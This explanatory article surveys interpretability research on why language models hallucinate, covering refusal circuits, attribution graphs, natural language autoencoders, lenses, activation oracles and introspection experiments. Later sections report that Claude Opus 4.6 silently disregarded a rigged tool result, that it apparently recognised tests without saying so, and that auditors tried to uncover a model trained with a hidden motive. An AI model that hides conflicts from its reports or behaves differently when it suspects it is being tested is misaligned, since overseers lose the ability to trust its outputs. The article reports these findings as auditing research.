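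The bigger limitation for explaining hallucinations is that Geva and colleagues used only sentences that the models completed correctly. One of their examples hints at how the same steps could produce a false answer, though the study doesn't test this. In GPT-2's state for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" scored highly, but so did "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the last step selected "Bangkok" for a question about where he governed, the model would produce the error through its ordinary recall process.

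### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

If a model has learned nothing about the subject, the last step has nothing useful to extract. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that identifies such cases. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

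A sparse autoencoder then split the hidden state at the end of each name into features. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, and kept the features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four types. One feature responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to "20 Angry Men".

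These features detect familiarity, like the probe in the earlier example, but the study also shows how they affect the model's answers. When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature to the states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also very large, about twice as long as the hidden state.

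The features also affect the recall mechanism. Some of the attention heads that extract attributes attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a famous name lowered that attention, and adding the known-entity feature raised it. A simple classifier could therefore read a signal that is known to affect a later step.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, its response was an apology stating that it could find no record of him. They traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features, which receive positive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Declining is therefore the default in this part of the network, and an unfamiliar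 name further activates the "can't answer" features.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers activate and suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model says "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name apparently random sports, including chess. Suppressing the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

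The researchers then examined a hallucination that they had not induced. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to name one. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited these known-answer features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper by Karpathy. The likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

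This comes closer than any probe to explaining a particular hallucination. It may also help explain why refusal training did so little to reduce associated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, since a familiar name would suppress the refusal.

But the account explains only why the model didn't refuse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model then made a plausible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is famous in that field, but they don't trace how it chose that paper. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

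### How attribution graphs are built, and what they leave out

The evidence from Haiku comes from attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. The transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer and reproduces the blocks' outputs from a small number of active features. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token.

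The imitation is imperfect, with a normalised error of 21.7% for Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also hold every attention weight at its value from the original run. With those fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication, and the total input to feature $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

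where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each product is an edge in the graph.

In a made-up example, a "can't answer" feature becomes active if its input is above 0. The chat format always adds 3 to that input, and the connection from a "known answer" feature has a weight of −2. For Batkin, the known-answer feature has an activity of 0 and the unfamiliar name adds 1, so the input is 4 and the model declines. For Jordan, the known-answer activity is 2.5, so the input is $3 - 5 = -2$ and the "can't answer" feature stays off. For Karpathy, the known-answer activity is only 1.6, but the input is $3 - 3.2 = -0.2$, so the "can't answer" feature still stays off.

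Real graphs are far larger and can have millions of edges for a short prompt. Software removes the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then sort the remaining features into labelled groups by hand. The result is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by intervening on that model.

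Several figures give an idea of how much these graphs capture:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How often does a graph give satisfying insight? | About a quarter of the prompts tried on Haiku |
| How often does the imitation predict the same token without error nodes? | 50%, for an 18-layer model and prompts it got right with under 80% confidence |
| In one example graph, how much influence from prompt to output runs through features alone? | 61% |
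| How well does a feature's influence in a graph predict the effect of removing it on other features? | Rank correlation of 0.72 |

The first figure is the researchers' rough estimate. They also say that even the successful cases show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample. This method will therefore usually not explain why Haiku hallucinated on a given occasion. The graphs are also less reliable across many layers, because differences between the imitation and the model grow from layer to layer after an intervention.

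Because the original graphs hold attention weights fixed, they can show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to one token and not another. Ferrando and colleagues' main mechanistic finding was that familiarity changes which tokens heads attend to, so these graphs would have missed it. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Other groups can now check such results on open models because several have built their own versions of the method, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report on the website Neuronpedia.

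### The commit-abstain circuit

Some unanswerable questions mention only familiar things, such as a question about an unsolved problem in medicine, so familiarity can't help a model recognize them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They argue that a model often contains signals that a question is unanswerable but answers anyway, and they look for the components responsible for this behavior.

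They start from the model's scores just before it writes its first word. They made a list $A$ of 17 tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and put every other token in $C$. The commit-abstain margin is the highest score in $C$ minus the highest score in $A$:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

A margin of zero or more means that the model prefers to answer. This preference matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases.

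In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B answered an unanswerable question with a margin of +3.25. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the best answering token was $e^{3.25} \approx 26$ times as likely as the best refusing one. If "Unfortunately" had a probability of 3%, the first word of the answer would have had about 77%.

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, Nguyen and colleagues can split the margin into contributions:

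$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x), \qquad v_k(x) = d(x) \cdot c_k(x)$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the vector that component $k$ adds at the last token, $d(x)$ is the direction that raises the best answering token's score relative to the best refusing one's, and $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the terms that come from no component. In the Qwen example, earlier layers pushed the margin up and later ones pulled it down, but the later ones would have had to lower it by more than another 3.25 for the model to decline. This split counts only direct effects, so if a head in layer 5 causes a block in layer 20 to push towards refusal, the push is attributed only to the block.

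The study covers ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. The questions come from three datasets: KUQ, which includes unsolved problems and future events; SQuAD 2.0, where the supplied passage may lack the answer; and MuSiQue, where one of the documents needed for the answer may be missing. On average, the margin was zero or higher for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also preferred to decline about 29% of the answerable questions, so answering too readily is not their only error.

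#### Finding the components

To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues first chose 72 to 87 candidate components per model, those whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. They multiplied each component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They then adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, without changing the model itself.

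From that starting point, they ran the adjustment twice more, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. A component counts as "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. Components whose gates followed the pressure in both runs are not in the circuit.

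The resulting circuits contain 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit in Llama 3.2 3B has 53 components, 33 of which promote commitment. The circuit's contributions alone give the correct sign of the margin in 88.4% of cases.

In all ten models, the components that promote commitment tend to come earlier than those that promote abstention. The running total of contributions follows a similar course. It rises through about the first 80% of the network, whether the model ends up wrongly answering or rightly declining. It then drops sharply when the model declines, but when the model answers, it keeps rising for a while before falling. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signals to abstain arrive late and are often too weak to reverse the commitment that has built up.

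#### How well the explanation holds up

The labels can be misleading. The procedure closes a gate if the component contributes more to answering on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. This component counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards answering in both cases, and more strongly when the model should decline.

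This makes some of the interventions hard to interpret. Removing the commitment-promoting components changed 31.7% of all decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to declining, although it should make models decline more often. It also lowered the margin's AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17. These components seem to account for much of the margin's ability to separate the two kinds of question, which is different from promoting commitment.

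Moderate amplification fits the labels better. Multiplying the outputs of the abstention-promoting components by 3 reduced wrongly answered questions on the test set from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongly declined ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Stronger amplification was no more effective, and at a factor of 1,000 the model still answered about 26% of unanswerable questions. By contrast, amplifying the commitment-promoting components reduced wrongly declined questions to nearly zero. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the push to answer is inherently stronger than the push to abstain.

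The definition of the margin may explain part of that asymmetry. At such extreme factors, the amplified component outweighs nearly everything else in the hidden state, and the model's output may be close to nonsense. Any first token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, so a badly disrupted model will usually appear to answer. The same bias could help explain why removing components of either kind mostly turned refusals into answers.

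The two cases that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail are also mixed evidence. The last column is the margin minus the circuit's contribution:

| Unanswerable question | Model | Margin | From the circuit | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis? | Llama 3.2 3B | +7.94 | +4.53 | +3.41 |
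| Many of whose key figures returned to parliament? | Ministral 3 3B | +1.37 | −5.22 | +6.59 |

In the first case, a single feed-forward block in layer 19 contributed +8.27 towards answering, which outweighed the rest of the circuit's total of −3.74 towards declining. In the second case, the circuit strongly favoured declining and the contribution towards answering came from outside it, so the circuit can't explain why the model answered.

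Neither answer was clearly a hallucination, either. Llama said that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring, which is at least plausible. The second question came with a passage stating that many of Labour's key figures had *not* returned to parliament. Ministral replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which roughly corrects the question's false premise. The experiment measures whether a model declines to answer when it should according to the dataset's label, which overlaps only partly with whether the model says something false.

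#### A classifier trained on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide, from the contributions of the circuit's components, whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than following the sign of the margin. It reduced wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets not used in training, it beat the margin for all twelve models tested, by 6.9 points on average.

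Most of that gain doesn't depend on understanding the circuit. The network was trained on labelled questions, unlike the margin's threshold. HaMI, a detector trained on the same questions but using ordinary hidden states, averaged 79.2%, only about 2 points below the network. The circuit's components do carry more of the relevant information than others, since a network trained on the same number of random components got 69.4%, about the same as the margin. But the researchers had selected the circuit's components partly for that property.

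The gain was also uneven, at about 22 points on KUQ and only 7 or 8 on the other two datasets. KUQ's questions about unsolved problems and future events may be recognisable from their wording, and none of the baselines used the question text alone.

### Relations that make it easy to invent an answer

The accounts so far concern the decision to answer. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (January 2026), Lu, Liu and colleagues examine why models invent answers more readily for some kinds of question than others. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, so that the only right response was to decline to answer. When asked, a model might instead place the invented star Bolo-03459 in the constellation Scorpius, or the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States.

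Their explanation is that some relations have a general rule inside the model. For real subjects, they recorded the hidden states of a subject, $s$, and of the matching answer, $o$, and fitted one linear formula per relation:

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

They measured how linear a relation is by how much closer the formula's prediction comes to the true answer's state than the subject's own state does, using cosine similarity on pairs kept out of the fitting:

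$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \big[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\big]$$

In the examples, a landmark's country scores 0.94 and a star's constellation 0.92, but a company's chief executive scores only 0.62. A formula that works for every landmark will also produce a country-like state for a landmark that doesn't exist. No such formula works for chief executives, so the model may be more likely to decline to answer.

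Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the rate of invented answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For real subjects, wrong answers tended to be more plausible when the relation was more linear. A wrong answer about who makes a product tended to be a real company, while a wrong answer about someone's father was often a person who doesn't seem to exist. When models answered, they also tended to be more accurate on more linear relations, so the same structure may help with known facts and hurt with unknown ones.

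With only 15 relations, a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.10 and 0.84. Ease of guessing could also explain the correlation, regardless of what happens inside the model, because the linear relations have few possible answers, such as constellations and countries, while there are an enormous number of possible chief executives. Lu and colleagues used statistical controls, which suggest that linearity adds something beyond ease of guessing, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. They didn't intervene on the formula's prediction, and they say they have no direct evidence of a causal mechanism.

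### Which errors the accounts cover

| Account | Behaviour it covers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step recall | Correct completions of short factual sentences | Blocking attention and switching off blocks |
| Known-entity features | Declining or inventing facts about named people and things | Adding, removing and suppressing features |
| Commit-abstain circuit | Answering questions labelled unanswerable | Gates, removal and amplification |
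| Relational linearity | Inventing an attribute for a subject that doesn't exist | Correlation across 15 relations |

These accounts are mostly compatible because they concern different parts of the process. A familiar name may switch off the refusal, a linear relation may make some answer easy to produce, and the balance at the output determines whether the model gives that answer. No study has tested all three together on the same model and questions, so this combined account is only a reasonable guess.

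Two studies seem to disagree about whether the model first leans toward answering or declining. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines by default and that recognition suppresses this default. Nguyen and colleagues found that the push to answer builds up before the push to decline, which comes late. Both could be right, because Lindsey and colleagues traced what activates a group of features, while Nguyen and colleagues added up direct effects on the first output token. A refusal feature could be on by default in the middle of the network and affect the output only near the end. The studies also used different models, and Nguyen and colleagues' questions about multiple sclerosis don't contain an unfamiliar name that could keep Haiku's default in place.

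None of these accounts explains errors from false associations. When a model says that Obama was born in Chicago or that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the subject is familiar and the question has an answer, so the model is right to attempt one. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Known-entity features could at most explain why the model didn't decline to answer, and they would be just as active if it correctly answered "Canberra".

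The recall mechanism is the natural place to look for these errors. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues that proposes two ways it can fail: early feed-forward blocks add too little information about the subject, or later layers fail to extract the right attribute. The second would fit the wrong answer "Sydney" if the model's state for Australia contains both Sydney and Canberra. But identifying the step that failed would not explain why it favoured "Sydney" over "Canberra". An explanation would have to show which components favoured "Sydney", and that changing them restores the right answer without damaging other answers.

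Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma's chat model whose activity before an answer predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, among questions the model answered rather than declined. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This suggests that the model represents something like uncertainty on these questions, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the wrong answer.

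### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one that would, because several different circuits can fit the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues drew attention to this identifiability problem in 2025. In an invented example, a model answers if the contributions of three components add up to at least 0, and declines otherwise. Component P always pushes towards answering, Q responds to whether the name is familiar, and R responds to whether the model has recalled the fact.

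| Question | P | Q | R | Whole model | P and Q only | P and R only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar name, fact recalled | +1 | +2 | +2 | +5, answers | +3, answers | +3, answers |
| Unfamiliar name, nothing recalled | +1 | −2 | −2 | −3, declines | −1, declines | −1, declines |
| Familiar name, fact not recalled | +1 | +2 | −2 | +1, answers | +3, answers | −1, declines |

A researcher who tests only the first two kinds of question will find two circuits of the same size that reproduce every decision. One suggests that the model declines because it doesn't recognise the name, and the other that it declines because it can't recall the fact. Removing Q alone or R alone changes no decisions, which would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Only the third kind of question, which resembles the one about Karpathy's papers, distinguishes the two circuits. Even on those questions, the better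 circuit leaves out R, which was pushing the model towards the right response.

Real models have plenty of this redundancy. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated. In the Jordan prompt, for example, one pathway runs through features specific to Jordan, and another promotes the names of sports in general because the question contains the word "sport". The neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined had close substitutes too.

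Nguyen and colleagues reran their procedure from ten random starting points and kept only components that had the same role in at least eight of the runs. When they quadrupled the number of candidates for three models, each circuit gained at most three components. Both checks are good evidence that the procedure gives a stable result, but a different procedure might still select other components that fit the decisions equally well.

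Ameisen and colleagues give an example of two methods that disagree. They asked a model to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and built one graph with their cross-layer transcoder and another with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activated one another. The cross-layer graph had a single early stage in place of that chain, which makes it much easier to read. But if the model builds up its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the cross-layer graph misdescribes how the model reaches "Denmark".

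## Describing activations in words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read, so researchers have also built tools that describe an activation in words. For "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a probe returns a score such as 0.83, whereas one of these tools might return "the model is recalling Australia's best-known city". Both outputs are computed from the same numbers, so the description needs the same tests as the score, both of what it detects and of whether the model uses that information, even though it looks much more like an explanation.

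### How a natural language autoencoder works

The most ambitious of these tools came from Anthropic in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation $h$ inserted where a word's vector would normally go. It writes four or five snippets of text. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is $\hat{h}$, the error is

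$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

Training updates both copies at once to reduce this error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained variance in Shen and colleagues' formula. FVE is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

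Starting from plain copies of the model worked poorly, because the verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Each NLA reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

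### What the training rewards

The error formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy the prompt so that the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. In early runs without the Claude-written lists, some NLAs produced garbled text while their FVE rose. The final method also penalises the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

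A readable description can still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor only needs text that identifies the activation. Suppose the activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. One description says the model is choosing Sydney as Australia's capital because it is the country's best-known city, and another says it is because the training data contained that false claim. If the reconstructor turns both descriptions into $(0.8, 0.6)$, both have an error of $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, so training does not favor the true one.

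True information can also go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down halves the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess still has an expected error of 2, the same as with no description. Lek and colleagues propose a variant, Flow-NLA, whose reward depends on the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

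### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so its answer was true but unfaithful to the tool's output. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and that the model later attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's.

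This partly explains how the model produced an unfaithful answer, which few detection studies can do. The evidence for the explanation comes from the graph, though, and the NLA suggested what to look for.

The NLA played a similar role when early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. Its descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

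The researchers also tested whether the model uses what an NLA describes. While Opus was writing a couplet, the descriptions at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the descriptions to refer to a mouse instead, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's state. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Replacing the state with the rebuilt "mouse" version changed nothing in Opus, though it worked at a different layer in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. The described state therefore has some influence on the rhyme, but the description may leave out much of what matters, or the plan may depend more on other layers.

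The most publicised result is that the model sometimes seemed to recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model "believes" it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readings indirectly. They made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the NLA's readings generally changed as expected.

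Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only how artificial a prompt looks would respond to these changes in the same way. As with the familiarity probe, the checks can't separate the property from its usual correlates.

A better test of accuracy used a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, so they knew the right answer. Without access to the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but auditors with other interpretability tools did so in less than 3%.

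### Invented details

NLAs also hallucinate. Some descriptions of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so they expected further training to reduce the errors, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

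Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models and also tested four that Anthropic had released. One judge model saw only an NLA's description of an activation and had to choose the original text's real continuation from ten candidates. Another compared each claim in the description with the original text.

| Model that the NLA describes | Continuation chosen correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
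|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can evidently contain a lot of information about an activation even if most of its claims don't match the text. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gives three different names, all wrong. The description still shows that the text is about a person's real name, which is probably what the reconstructor needed.

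The last column may exaggerate the problem, because a claim counts as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it. A correct description of a rhyme the model is planning would presumably fail this check. The check can also miss errors, which is worse for anyone who wants to explain a hallucination. It covers only claims about the text, but an explanation of "Sydney" would be a claim about the model's processing, and there is no transcript of that to compare it with.

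### The Jacobian lens

Simpler tools output a ranked list of words. The logit lens, which Geva and colleagues used to read "Marvel" from the hidden state for "Iron Man", assumes that a middle layer encodes words the same way as the last layer. This assumption is less accurate for earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for the difference with the Jacobian lens.

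A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how small changes to a hidden state affect the final states at that token and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The average, $J$, translates a state $h$ into the last layer's format, and the output matrix $W$ then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

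$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(Jh)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. Averaging over many prompts picks out words that a state tends to make the model say, even if the model isn't about to say them now. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The top words included "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers.

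The lens has better causal support than most probes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it. Swapping the lens's "soccer" direction with its "rugby" direction made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Lens directions are bound to have some influence on the output, since $J$ measures effects on it, so the researchers ran a further test. They took a separately derived vector for each concept and split it into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part, which contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength worked in 5%.

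These results concern what a model can report. The part of a state that the lens can express, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The basic lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The lens could therefore miss a signal of falsehood.

The lens can miss information that a probe can read. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two models navigate a grid and tried to predict each model's next move from its activations. Choosing the direction word that the lens ranked highest gave accuracies of 0.27 and 0.33, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Linear probes at the same layers reached 0.80 and 0.50 on tokens where the lens gave high scores to direction words in general. The lens helped locate the information, but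 a linear probe was needed to read it. So if the lens doesn't show "Canberra" before a model answers "Sydney", the right answer may still be decodable.

The J++ lens, an October revision by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*), deals with noise in the average. They group similar activations, calculate a Jacobian for each group, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. They also filter out spurious words. In their tests, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

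### Activation oracles

Unlike NLAs and the Jacobian lens, an activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the text it came from is positive. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this by inserting activations into them along with questions. According to the forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the training data had about a million examples, 600,000 of which asked for the words before or after the token the activation came from.

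Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports tests of the oracles on four auditing tasks unlike their training. Some of the tasks used activations from models with extra training. Such a model may have learned something that its prompt doesn't mention, which an oracle can't find just by recovering the prompt.

For other tasks, an oracle's ability to recover the prompt from an activation is a serious problem. If an oracle is asked whether "Sydney" is a hallucination, it might infer from the activation that the text was about Australia's capital, then answer from what it learned in its own training. It would be judging an imprecise copy of the text from the outside, and its answer would reveal nothing about what the first model represented. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports both recovery of the text and reliance on the oracle's own training. When a reasoning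 model changed course, the oracle's correct explanations seemed mostly to repeat nearby keywords. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own training. Oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, and could detect subtle steering before it showed in the text.

A useful control is to ask the same questions without supplying an activation, since any remaining accuracy must come from the oracle or the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rephrasing the question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced hallucination and vagueness.

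### The model's own report

Asking the model about its own internal states would take much less work, but a plausible answer could come from text about how such models work. To check the answer, researchers need to know what the state contains. In experiments from late 2025, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Space Daily reports in *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026) that Claude Opus succeeded about one time in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey concludes that models have some introspective awareness but that it is "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

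Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that these reports come from the J-space. Models reported an injected concept far more often when the researchers injected the part of its vector in the J-space than when they injected the rest. With no injection, a model pressed to name a thought was most likely to say "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model read the question.

Detecting an injection may not require introspection, however. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their internal states from changes to their input, so they may detect only that something is unusual. In another test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection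 in AI*, count a report as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outsider could learn with the same computation or less. For a self-report about a hallucination, the outsider could use a linear probe, which takes very little computation.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of injection experiments and repeats several of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. One complication is that models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, regardless of what they can detect. Shiller doesn't rule out introspection in the most capable models, which outsiders can't test in this way, but he argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that the models are different.

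Even reliable introspection would have limited use against hallucinations. The models in Lu's experiment confidently judged some of their own wrong answers to be correct, and an accurate report of that judgment would repeat the mistake.

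## Probes in deployed systems, and whether trust requires an explanation

Some AI companies already read their models' internal states to watch for bad behaviour, although nobody can fully explain how such a model works. OpenAI and Anthropic describe systems for detecting misconduct, such as an agent acting without authorisation, rather than false answers. But they face the same choice as anyone who wants to rely on a hallucination probe, which is whether to trust a detector because it has a good record or wait until somebody can explain why it works.

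### Two research teams change direction

Interpretability is the study of how models work internally. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Google DeepMind's team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but in December 2025 it announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, though it couldn't rule out success with more time. It now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and uses the simplest method that works, even if that method never reads an internal state.

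One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into readable features. The researchers had predicted that a probe built on these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. They still value sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for, such as Ferrando and colleagues' features for known and unknown names. But they write that the Ferrando work mattered more as evidence for the method than for what it revealed about hallucination.

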